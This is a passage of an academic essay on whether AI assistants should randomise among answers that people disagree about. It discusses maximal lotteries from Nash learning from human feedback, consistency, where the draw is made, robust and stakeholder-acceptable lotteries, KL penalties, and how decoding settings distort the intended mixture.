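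Finally, the prompts have to matter about equally to the user. Getting her favourite kind of reply to a question about dinner does little to make up for an unhelpful one when she asks whether to put her savings into a business.

### Asking again

The lottery has an advantage over a fixed answer when a dissatisfied user submits the same question again. If the model always gives C, a user who wants the blunt verdict will never see it by repeating her question. Under the lottery, she has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once in five independent draws.

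For a member of the 35% group, the probability of seeing C in five draws is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Someone who ranks B first has a 97% chance of seeing it within five draws. On average, people have to ask twice to get B, a little over three times to get A and five times to get C, so the group least likely to get its first choice from a single draw also has to ask the most times. Five draws have only a 51% chance of showing all three answers, whereas a model that avoided repeating itself would show them all in three.

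Most users will probably ask for a gentler tone or more detail rather than submit the same question five times and read five reviews. Such a request is a new prompt with more information about what they want, and a model that had started with a fixed answer could respond to it just as well.

Redrawing also raises an old problem for the ex ante view. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, recalls the objection that if a coin toss is fair because it equalises people's prospects, there seems to be reason to toss again as soon as the result is known, because their prospects are then unequal. He cites a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let the decision depend on the past, so that one toss is enough.

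According to that reply, a user who received the blunt verdict has already had her chance, and fairness doesn't require a second draw. But unlike a second draw for a kidney, which would take something away from the winner, a second answer takes nothing from anyone, so the developer has no reason to refuse it.

### A draw that users don't know about

A user who asks a question once and reads the reply cannot tell that a draw took place. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume in their examples that people don't know their chances, so no one gets any pleasure from anticipating a win. The lottery then adds nothing to the well-being of a user who gets her last choice, so any value her chance had must lie in fairness.

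On the distributive view, that value doesn't depend on her knowing about it, just as an heir can receive a fair share of an estate before hearing of the will. On the prophylactic view, a secret draw can still prevent favouritism, but it gives no one evidence that it has. A user who sees one blunt reply can't tell whether it came from an impartial lottery or reflects the developer's preference for bluntness.

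Saying nothing about the draw can also mislead her, even if all three answers are accurate. People tend to read tone as part of an assessment, so a founder who gets encouraging advice may conclude that her plan is better than most. Under the lottery, the tone depends on the draw and carries no information about the plan.

A short notice could correct this by explaining that people disagree about the best way to answer, that the model chose among several kinds of reply at random, and that asking again may produce a different kind. The user would then know not to read much into the tone. She still couldn't check the probabilities from her own reply, but an auditor could estimate them by sampling. About 140 draws would normally be enough to distinguish a 20% rate for C from a 30% rate.

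But disclosure doesn't make the drawn answer more popular. It also weakens the case for drawing at all, especially if the notice describes the other kinds of reply. On average, 65.5% of users won't have received their first choice, and they can now ask for it. The probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would then decide the final answer only for users who didn't ask.

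## Consistency, and the level at which the draw is made

A user who reads a single reply can't tell that the model drew it at random, but two users who compare replies might notice. Suppose two founders submit identical business plans with the same question. Under the maximal lottery, both get the blunt verdict (A) with probability 0.09, the detailed critique (B) with probability 0.25 and encouraging advice (C) with probability 0.04. These sum to 0.38, so the founders get different kinds of answer 62% of the time.

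People might expect three kinds of consistency from an assistant. A user who asks the same question twice might expect the same answer both times. Two users who ask the same question might expect the same answer. And any user might expect the replies within one conversation not to contradict each other, so that a model that has called a plan hopeless doesn't then recommend hiring staff for it. "The same answer" here means the same kind of answer, since a change of wording alone harms nobody.

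An assistant can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, if it remembers what it told each user, it can always give the same person the same answer and still give two founders different answers.

### The case for consistency

One argument is that like cases should be treated alike. If one founder gets the blunt verdict and gives up while the other gets encouragement and carries on, nothing about the founders or their plans explains the difference. Such inconsistency matters more when the users are competing. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two applicants for the same job who ask an assistant what to revise for the interview and get different lists of topics.

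A defender of the lottery can reply that both founders had the same chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) applies a standard of this kind to research grant lotteries, where applicants with similar reviews should have similar chances of selection. But a funder can't give everyone a grant, so some equally good applicants have to lose. An assistant can give both founders the same answer, so equal chances are a weaker justification for treating them differently.

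The maximal lottery doesn't always provide similar chances either. Goldberg and colleagues want small changes in review scores to cause only small changes in the chances of selection, and they criticise existing grant lotteries in which a one-point change in one review can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. The maximal lottery's probabilities can shift further. Suppose 49% of people rank the answers B, C, A when the question is "Is my business plan any good?", but 51% do when it is "What do you think of my business plan?" B becomes the Condorcet winner under the second wording, so without regularisation the probability of a blunt verdict can drop from 0.50 to zero.

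Another argument is that people act on what an assistant tells them. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' reliance on a language model's advice was already 83% on the first trial. When participants learned the correct answers, they adjusted their reliance to how good the advice had been. A founder gets no such feedback on whether bluntness or encouragement was the right response to her plan. People may also be influenced by inconsistent advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice influenced moral judgments despite being inconsistent. A random draw may therefore influence what people do without their discounting it as random.

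Consistency also makes a developer easier to hold to account. A developer whose model always gives B can review that answer before release, explain why the model gives it and correct it for everyone at once. With the lottery, the developer must be able to defend all three answers, since even C, the least likely, would reach about 200,000 of every million people. The paper on information-consistent recommendations mentions a tribunal in British Columbia that found liability for a chatbot's misstatement, and concludes that even occasional unreliability can create legal exposure. A record of each draw would let the developer reconstruct how a particular founder got C, but the explanation would still be a random number.

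### The same answer everywhere

The main argument against consistency is that a fixed answer disappoints the same people every time. A single adviser with odd tastes does limited harm, because clients can go to someone else. But if millions of people use one assistant, or many assistants behave alike, the people poorly served by the fixed answers have fewer alternatives.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make this argument about jobs, medical treatment and other scarce goods. They report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring software. If these companies rank applicants the same way, a person whom the software underrates can be rejected for every job she applies for. They call this systemic exclusion and measure it by the share of people who get a negative outcome from every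 decision-maker.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. If each employer instead holds its own lottery with equal chances, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten.

The same measure works for an assistant. Suppose each user asks ten different questions, preferences on each question are the same as in the business-plan example, and each user stays in the same group throughout. Getting one's last choice counts as a negative outcome.

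| Policy over ten questions | Users who get their last choice every time | Average number of last choices per user |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 35% | 3.5 |
| Always C | 25% | 2.5 |
| Lottery, with a new draw for each question | 0.03% | 3.45 |
| Lottery, with one draw per user for all ten questions | 34.5% | 3.45 |

With separate draws, almost no users always lose, but the average user gets almost one more last choice than if the model always gave C. Someone who thinks that ten bad answers for one person are much worse than one bad answer for each of ten people could accept this. With one draw per user, the lottery does worse on both measures than always giving C, so randomising protects people from systematic bad treatment only if the draws are sufficiently independent.

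Jain and colleagues also argue that decision-makers often can't tell who has the strongest claim. In a standard census dataset used to predict income, 95% of people share the same recorded features with examples from both the high-income and low-income classes. A rule that always picks the person with the highest predicted score treats an uncertain prediction as certain and can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. A preference model can also be wrong about which answer people prefer, and a fixed policy then repeats the error for every user.

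I think this argument is considerably weaker for chatbots than for jobs. Answers aren't scarce, and a user who dislikes encouragement can ask for something blunter or try another assistant, though switching helps less if they all answer alike. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of models' moral judgments about healthcare, cites several papers that find limited diversity in language models' responses. The argument is strongest for users who don't know what else they could have asked for.

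### Questions of fact and questions of taste

How much consistency matters depends on the question. If two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a wrong answer isn't worth giving, however many people prefer it. The same applies to safety advice when one answer would put the user at greater risk.

Models already contradict themselves on some questions of this kind. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 prompts about security and privacy to five models ten times each. The models answered between 89.6% (Qwen 3) and 97.4% (Llama 4) of the prompts consistently. In one case, Claude 4.7 listed two guarantees of HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, in one reply and insisted in another that there was only one. Both replies scored at least 9 for quality. Rating answers one at a time can miss a contradiction that would confuse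 a user who saw both.

Contradictions can also arise within a conversation. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) tests models over eight rounds of follow-up messages. A GPT model with no assigned role was right 74.7% of the time in the first round and 69.6% to 71.9% in each later round. These averages would look the same whether the model kept its correct answers throughout or kept switching between right and wrong answers on different questions.

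For matters of taste, different answers can all be good. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) asked 19 people, nearly all students, to look at GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. Each person saw a single answer, a set of ten, and another set of ten with the similarities highlighted. The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, but the interviews suggested that the type of question mattered. When the ten answers to a logic puzzle disagreed, one participant concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Of the four people who saw advice on work-life balance, one trusted the model more because she could always find something she approved of, while another noticed that the advice conflicted.

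Swoopes and colleagues conclude that disagreement among answers was more welcome in advice. They interviewed only four people, who could read all ten answers and take what they liked. Under the lottery, a user gets one answer without seeing the others. The interviews therefore support letting users choose among answers more than they support choosing one at random.

Questions about moral values are harder to classify. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, 19 model configurations answered each moral question about healthcare ten times on a rating scale. A model's most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of its replies, depending on the question. In ten draws from the business-plan lottery, the most common answer would make up about 55% on average. The comparison is rough, because neighbouring ratings differ less than a blunt verdict and encouragement do. Still, it suggests that the lottery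 would make a model noticeably less consistent than these models are on moral questions.

A developer could fix the facts and warnings in an answer and draw only its tone or emphasis at random. The paper on information-consistent recommendations similarly allows personalisation to add nuance to a conversation but not to change core information. This separation can be hard to maintain, as in the business plan example. If the detailed critique includes a warning that the market is too small, the encouraging advice has to include it too, and may then no longer be the answer that 35% of people liked best.

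### One game for each prompt

NLHF doesn't settle how consistent the answers should be. Its objective averages over prompts, so it splits into a separate game for each one. Let $d(x)$ be the share of prompts that are $x$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to that prompt. Then

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_x d(x) \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi'(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

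The part of the sum for one prompt contains only the probabilities that the two policies use for that prompt. If each policy is free to choose these separately for every prompt, the best overall policy simply plays the best strategy in each game:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_x d(x)\, \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid x)} \min_{\pi'(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi'(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

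A penalty for moving away from the reference policy splits in the same way if it is also an average over prompts. In a real network, training on one prompt affects the answers to others because all prompts share the same parameters. That is a limitation of the network, and the objective itself does not link the prompts.

Every term in the objective compares one response from $\pi$ with one response from its rival, so the objective doesn't depend on how responses from $\pi$ are correlated with each other. Suppose a user asks two questions that each have the business-plan lottery. If the model draws separately for each question, she gets two answers of the same kind 38% of the time. If it uses one draw for both, she always does. The model could also ensure that she never does by answering exactly one of the two questions, chosen at random, with B, and the other with A 60% of the time and C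 40% of the time. In all three cases, each question gets A with probability 0.3, B with 0.5 and C with 0.2, and the policy ties with every rival.

The training data have the same gap, because annotators compare two responses to a prompt without seeing what another user received. We can't tell from their choices whether they would mind the difference. Consistency within a conversation is an exception, because the earlier replies are part of the later prompt. If the model has just given a blunt verdict, annotators can see that sudden encouragement doesn't fit and mark it down. NLHF can therefore train a model to keep a conversation coherent if the training data include multi-turn conversations.

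### Where to make the draw

A developer who wants the equilibrium probabilities can therefore choose how often to draw. Goldberg and colleagues make the same point about grants, where a funder who has set each applicant's chance of selection can use any sampling method that produces those chances. An assistant could draw for each response, each conversation or each user. It could also draw once when a new model version comes out and use that result for everyone until the next release.

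The draw can also be made once per question. The developer could compute the random number from the user's account number and the question, so that a user gets the same answer whenever she repeats a question but a fresh draw for any other question. If the developer leaves out the account number, everyone who asks a given question gets the same answer. Either method needs a way to recognise when two differently worded prompts ask the same thing.

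The table compares these options for ten different questions, each asked in a new conversation and each using the business-plan lottery. The last column is for a user who always ranks B last. Before any draw, all six options give her the same chances on each question.

| The model makes a new draw for | Same user asks again and gets the same kind of answer | Two users get the same kind of answer | She gets B on all ten questions |
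|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | 38% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Each conversation | 38% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Each user and question | 100% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Each user, for all questions | 100% | 38% | 50% |
| Each question, for all users | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Each model version, for all users and questions | 100% until the next release | 100% | 50% |

Drawing separately for each response gives the least consistency. Drawing once per conversation leaves the figures in the table unchanged but keeps the tone steady across follow-up questions. A user who dislikes the tone then has to say so or start a new conversation.

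One draw per user gives each person a predictable assistant that she can learn to read. But the user who ranks B last then has a 50% chance of getting it every time, whereas with separate draws she is very unlikely to get it ten times in a row ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). On average she gets B five times out of ten either way, but with one draw she gets it either ten times or not at all.

Drawing once for each combination of user and question seems the best compromise for someone who wants to keep the lottery. A user gets the same answer when she returns to a question, and a bad draw on one question doesn't carry over to the others. Submitting the question again would no longer give her a different answer, so the assistant would need some other way for her to ask for one. The two founders who compare replies could also still find that they got different answers.

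Making one draw per question for all users solves the founders' problem, but after the draw the model has a fixed answer. With separate draws, about 34.5% of users get their last choice. With a shared draw, the figure is 40% if A comes up, 35% if B does and 25% if C does. A developer willing to give everyone the same answer could choose C directly and guarantee the lowest of these figures, so the only reason left to draw would be that the chance itself has value.

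With one draw per model version, a whole group can lose on every question until the next release. If B is drawn, the 35% group gets its last choice each time, which is the kind of systemic exclusion that Jain and colleagues hope to reduce by randomising.

The developer can also make users' luck more even than independent draws do. For each user, the assistant could shuffle a deck of ten cards, three marked A, five marked B and two marked C, and draw one without replacement for each new question. The chances on any given question are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, but after ten questions every user has had three blunt verdicts, five critiques and two encouraging answers. The user who ranks B last gets her last choice five times, and so does everyone else in her group, but members of the 25% group get theirs only twice.

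### Lotteries over whole models

In some recent proposals, the lottery selects a whole model instead of an answer. If one model always answers A, another B and a third C, a lottery over the three can reproduce the business-plan probabilities. But a lottery over models uses the same probabilities for every prompt, and the probabilities that are best overall can be a poor choice for particular prompts.

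Suppose 80% of people prefer model X to model Y on coding questions, but only 30% do on personal advice, and the two kinds of question are equally common. X wins 55% of comparisons overall, so the maximal lottery over the two models always uses X. A separate maximal lottery for each kind of question would use X for coding and Y for advice. That policy would win 60% of comparisons against always using X.

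#### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues address a similar problem with groups of users, some of whom a maximal lottery over models can serve badly. Their robust lottery replaces the single table of margins $M$ with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of tables that the developer considers possible, such as those for different mixes of user groups. It then picks the lottery with the best result in the worst case:

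$$p^* \in \arg\max_p \, \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \, \min_q \, \sum_{i,\,j} p(i)\, q(j)\, M(i,j).$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one table, this is the ordinary maximal lottery.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with three models and two language groups, where every majority within each group is 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, with model 1 preferred to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. If 51% of the population speaks English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always uses it, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. If 49% speaks English, the maximal lottery uses models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each.

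The lottery that is robust to every mix of the two groups picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in either language, whichever model it is compared with. Always using model 1 can win as few as 20% of comparisons among Spanish speakers.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested the method on votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers. When they grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the robust lottery as 36.3% Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% DeepSeek R1, 27.4% an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

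The method is meant for evaluation, where it identifies a set of strong models that complement each other. Using it to assign users to models would waste information, because the provider can see the language of each prompt. In the example with three models, the provider could always use model 1 for English speakers and give Spanish speakers each model a third of the time. Both groups would then have a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons. Robust lotteries also give up population-consistency, one of the axioms that support maximal lotteries.

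#### Lotteries that every stakeholder accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, drop majority comparisons altogether. Each stakeholder gives every option a score and has a minimum standard. She accepts a lottery if its expected score is at least that standard:

$$\sum_j x_j\, u_i(j) \ge \tau_i,$$

where $x_j$ is the probability of option $j$, $u_i(j)$ is stakeholder $i$'s score for it and $\tau_i$ is her threshold. The developer doesn't know the scores or thresholds and can only ask whether she would accept a particular lottery.

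Their example has three options and three stakeholders:

| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score for option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Score for option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum expected score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

No option on its own is acceptable to all three stakeholders. All three accept a lottery over the options with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, which gives them expected scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32.

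To find such a lottery, the algorithm presents a candidate to the stakeholders, who accept or reject it. When someone rejects it, the algorithm determines which lotteries she would accept by mixing an option she accepts with one she rejects and varying the proportions until her answer changes. It then looks for a lottery that satisfies everyone whose preferences it has determined so far. The stakeholders' answers can reflect how much they dislike an option, which pairwise preferences leave out.

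The same test applies to the business plan, again with 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. If each group requires an expected score of at least 0.5, the maximal lottery passes and no fixed answer does. If each requires at least 1, only the uniform draw passes. If each requires more than 1, nothing passes, because the three groups' scores always add up to 3.

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) considers what to do when no lottery satisfies everyone. It describes a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, the averages are about 0.47% and 8.7%. A safety team that tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies would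 accept this mixture, and so would a hospital that tolerates at most 9% refusals. The strict version alone would refuse too often for the hospital, and the lenient version alone would give too many harmful replies for the safety team. If a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital's limit allows at most 70%.

Teh and Goldberg then look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject. They prove that if there are at least three options, a developer who chooses deterministically whom to ask can guarantee nothing to the stakeholders left out. Asking a random sample does give a guarantee for the whole population, so the useful randomness here is in choosing whom to consult. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a lottery based on a random sample of 120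 had, on average, fewer than 10 rejections above the minimum possible.

The chatbot's average rates are the same whether the developer draws a version for each conversation or for each customer, but the hospital's actual refusal rate can differ. If each of its conversations gets a separate draw, the rate will settle near 8.7% as requests accumulate. If the developer assigns the hospital's whole account to one version, the rate will be near 12% with probability two thirds and near 2% otherwise. The average across possible draws is still within the 9% limit, but there is a two-thirds chance that the hospital's rate will exceed it. Teh and Goldberg acknowledge that their model doesn't cover stakeholders who care about variance as well as the average.

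Separate draws make it easier for someone who is trying to get a harmful reply to succeed. A user who starts five conversations has an 87% chance of reaching the lenient version at least once. With one draw per account, two thirds of such users would never reach it unless they opened another account.

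## How decoding and training change the mixture

The assistant has to give A, B and C with the intended probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, wherever the developer places the random draw. Training with NLHF usually produces different probabilities, because developers penalise moves away from the reference policy. Decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text, can change the mixture again.

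### The pull of the initial model

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model is more accurate for responses like those in its training data, and a developer may want to stay near a model that is known to be safe. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With a reference policy $\mu$, typically the initial model, and a weight $\tau$, the payoff becomes

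$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For a single prompt, it satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

The policy gives each response its probability under the initial model, scaled up or down by a factor that grows with how often people prefer that response to the policy's own answers. Suppose the initial model mostly encourages people, giving A with probability 0.1, B with 0.2 and C with 0.7. The last column shows how often people prefer the best fixed answer to the policy's answers.

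| Penalty weight | A | B | C | Best fixed rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 59.5% |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 59.5% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 56.6% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 50.5% |
| No penalty | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |

A's probability first falls from 0.10 to 0.06, because C beats A heavily and the model still outputs C very often at $\tau = 0.1$. It then rises to 0.30, so the probabilities don't move steadily toward the lottery.

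The penalty also produces variety when people agree, so varied answers are not evidence that the model is reflecting disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers the first of two answers and the initial model gives each half the time. The equilibrium policy still gives the second answer 38% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 0.7% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. If only 51% of people prefer the first answer, the policy gives the second 47.5% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. This is close to the 49% who prefer the second answer only because the initial model was evenly split. If the initial model had given the second answer 90% of the time, the policy would give it 89% of the time.

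Lowering $\tau$ brings the equilibrium closer to the lottery but makes it harder to reach. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, is within a KL divergence of $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ of the equilibrium after $T$ steps. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 8 million at $\tau = 0.01$. Training may be faster, since this is only an upper bound. But the proof assumes that the algorithm can set every response's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

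Removing the penalty creates a different problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, point out that with mirror descent, a standard method for such games, the policy circles around the equilibrium without settling there. Only the average of all the policies during training converges. A developer who stops training releases whatever mixture the model has reached by then. To use the average, the developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each reply.

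Wang and colleagues instead solve a series of penalised games, using the equilibrium of each as the reference policy for the next. Because the reference policy changes too, the initial model's influence fades, and they prove that the equilibria converge to that of the game without a penalty.

Win rates, the usual test of such methods, wouldn't reveal a wrong mixture. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, preferred every trained model's summaries to the initial model's in at least 94% of comparisons. That shows a large improvement, but a model that always gave B would win as often against the business-plan lottery as the lottery would against itself.

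### Decoding as if it acted on whole answers

Suppose training has succeeded and the model gives the three answers probabilities of exactly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The effect of each decoding setting is easiest to see if the setting acts directly on these answers.

Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}.$$

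Sampling at temperature $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers, and higher ones even the probabilities out. Sampling at $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities, giving 0.09, 0.25 and 0.04, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model gives A with probability 0.237, B with 0.658 and C with 0.105. In 54% of comparisons, people prefer a model that always gives A to this one.

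Top-p sampling ranks the options by probability, keeps the smallest group of top options whose total reaches $p$, and rescales their probabilities. With $p = 0.75$, it keeps B and A, which total 0.8, and drops C, so the 35% of people who like C best never get it. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature goes to zero, always takes the most likely option. Here it picks B, as does the deterministic variant of the voting rule.

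In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it has a strictly lower one. The probability of returning $y$ is then

$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The reward model fitted to the business-plan preferences ranks C first, B second and A last. Best-of-$n$ returns C with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, with four draws, and 97% with sixteen. It thus brings back the answer that fully optimised RLHF would have given.

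| Setting | A | B | C | Best fixed rival | Rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | None | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.658 | 0.105 | A | 54% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.322 | 0.415 | 0.263 | C | 52% |
| Top-p 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | A | 56% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 60% |
| Best of 4 | 0.008 | 0.402 | 0.590 | B | 59% |

Neither raising nor lowering the temperature preserves the lottery. At $T = 2$, the model gives more varied answers but loses to a model that always gives C.

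### Tokens, wordings and kinds of answer

In practice, temperature and top-p act on one token at a time, and each kind of answer has many wordings with their own probabilities.

Suppose A has 2 equally likely wordings, B has 50 and C has 10. Each wording of A then has probability 0.15, each wording of B has 0.01 and each wording of C has 0.02. The critique is the likeliest kind of answer, but the likeliest string is a blunt verdict. If an answer has total probability $p$ spread evenly over $N$ wordings, applying a temperature to whole strings makes its new probability proportional to

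$$N \left(\frac{p}{N}\right)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 0.5$ this is $p^2/N$, which comes to 0.045 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.004 for C. After rescaling, A gets 83%, and 69% of people would prefer a model that always gave C. The temperature calculation depends on how many clones each answer has, but a maximal lottery doesn't.

Token-level sampling usually gives yet another result, because it rescales after every token. The probability of the string $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ becomes

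$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The result depends on where in the text the answers diverge. Consider two extreme cases with the same 62 strings and the same string probabilities. In one, the opening token settles whether the answer is A, B or C, and later tokens settle the wording. In the other, each string has a different opening token, so that token already settles the exact wording.

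| Setting | Opening token settles the kind of answer | Opening token settles the exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | A 30%, B 50%, C 20% | A 30%, B 50%, C 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | A 23.7%, B 65.8%, C 10.5% | A 83.3%, B 9.3%, C 7.4% |
| Top-p 0.75 | A 37.5%, B 62.5%, C 0% | A 40%, B 33.3%, C 26.7% |
| Greedy decoding | Always B | Always A |

At a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed, the two models behave identically. At $T = 0.5$, one gives the blunt verdict about a quarter of the time and the other gives it five times out of six. Real replies fall between these extremes, and a developer can't predict the effect of a setting from the intended probabilities.

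Even mild settings can change the mixture. Suppose A and B each have a single opening token while C has ten, each with probability 0.02. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the openings of A and B but only five of C's, so C falls from 20% to 11%. Best-of-$n$ avoids this problem because it compares complete replies. If the reward depends only on the kind of answer, the number of wordings makes no difference, and C still gets 59% with four draws.

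### Narrower output after preference training

A lottery needs a model that can produce several kinds of answer, and there is evidence that current models often don't. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They converted the responses into vectors to measure their similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same question exceeded 0.8. Raising the temperature to 2 and using min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, still left 61.2% of response pairs above 0.8. Responses from different models also resembled each other.

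The similarity threshold exaggerates the problem, however. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated questions as their baseline. Responses to the same question share a topic and often a format, so they look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas exceeded the 0.8 threshold. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves to some extent, but without a sample of human responses we can't tell whether they do so more than people do.

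Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each response said, which is closer to what a lottery requires. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% did.

This could still be the right behaviour under NLHF if the river metaphor is the Condorcet winner. To find out, researchers would need pairwise preferences between the metaphors as well as their frequencies.

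A result from Jiang and colleagues raises a more direct concern for NLHF. They collected 25 human judgments for each example and found that language models and reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about responses of similar overall quality. A lottery might be needed in these cases, and its probabilities depend on accurate estimates of the shares.

#### Familiar wordings

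Part of the narrowing may come from the annotators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward as the true quality of a response plus a bonus for typicality, measured by its log-probability under the initial model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \mu(y).$$

With a penalty of weight $\tau$, the policy that RLHF aims at is then

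$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)^{1 + \alpha/\tau}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\tau}.$$

Among equally good responses, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature of the initial model. If $\alpha$ equals $\tau$, the exponent is 2, which matches a temperature of 0.5 on whole strings. In the business-plan example, the model would then give A 83% of the time, although nobody thinks A is better.

To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. Annotators rated the more typical response as more helpful, and the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they don't translate directly into an exponent for a whole reply. The more typical response may also be clearer, and matching on correctness doesn't rule that out.

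The bias would affect NLHF differently. Suppose A's familiar phrasing wins it an extra five percentage points in each comparison, so that 65% prefer A to B and only 70% prefer C to A. The margin rule then gives A 0.3, B 0.4 and C 0.3. The extra support for A leaves its own probability unchanged but moves 0.1 from B to C.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several responses, each with a probability. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response, although *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports similar results from asking for all the answers. Either method could make A, B and C appear again. But the probabilities that the model writes down are meant to approximate what it learned in pretraining, and nothing ties them to the margins between the answers. *PRISM* (2026) notes that post-training data and the learned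 weights can also cause the narrowing, so it needn't come from decoding.

### Models asked to choose at random

A developer might try to avoid all this by telling the model the three probabilities and asking it to choose. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, a study of social bias, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of random choice. They gave models two options, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James, without enough information to decide, and then swapped the order of the options.

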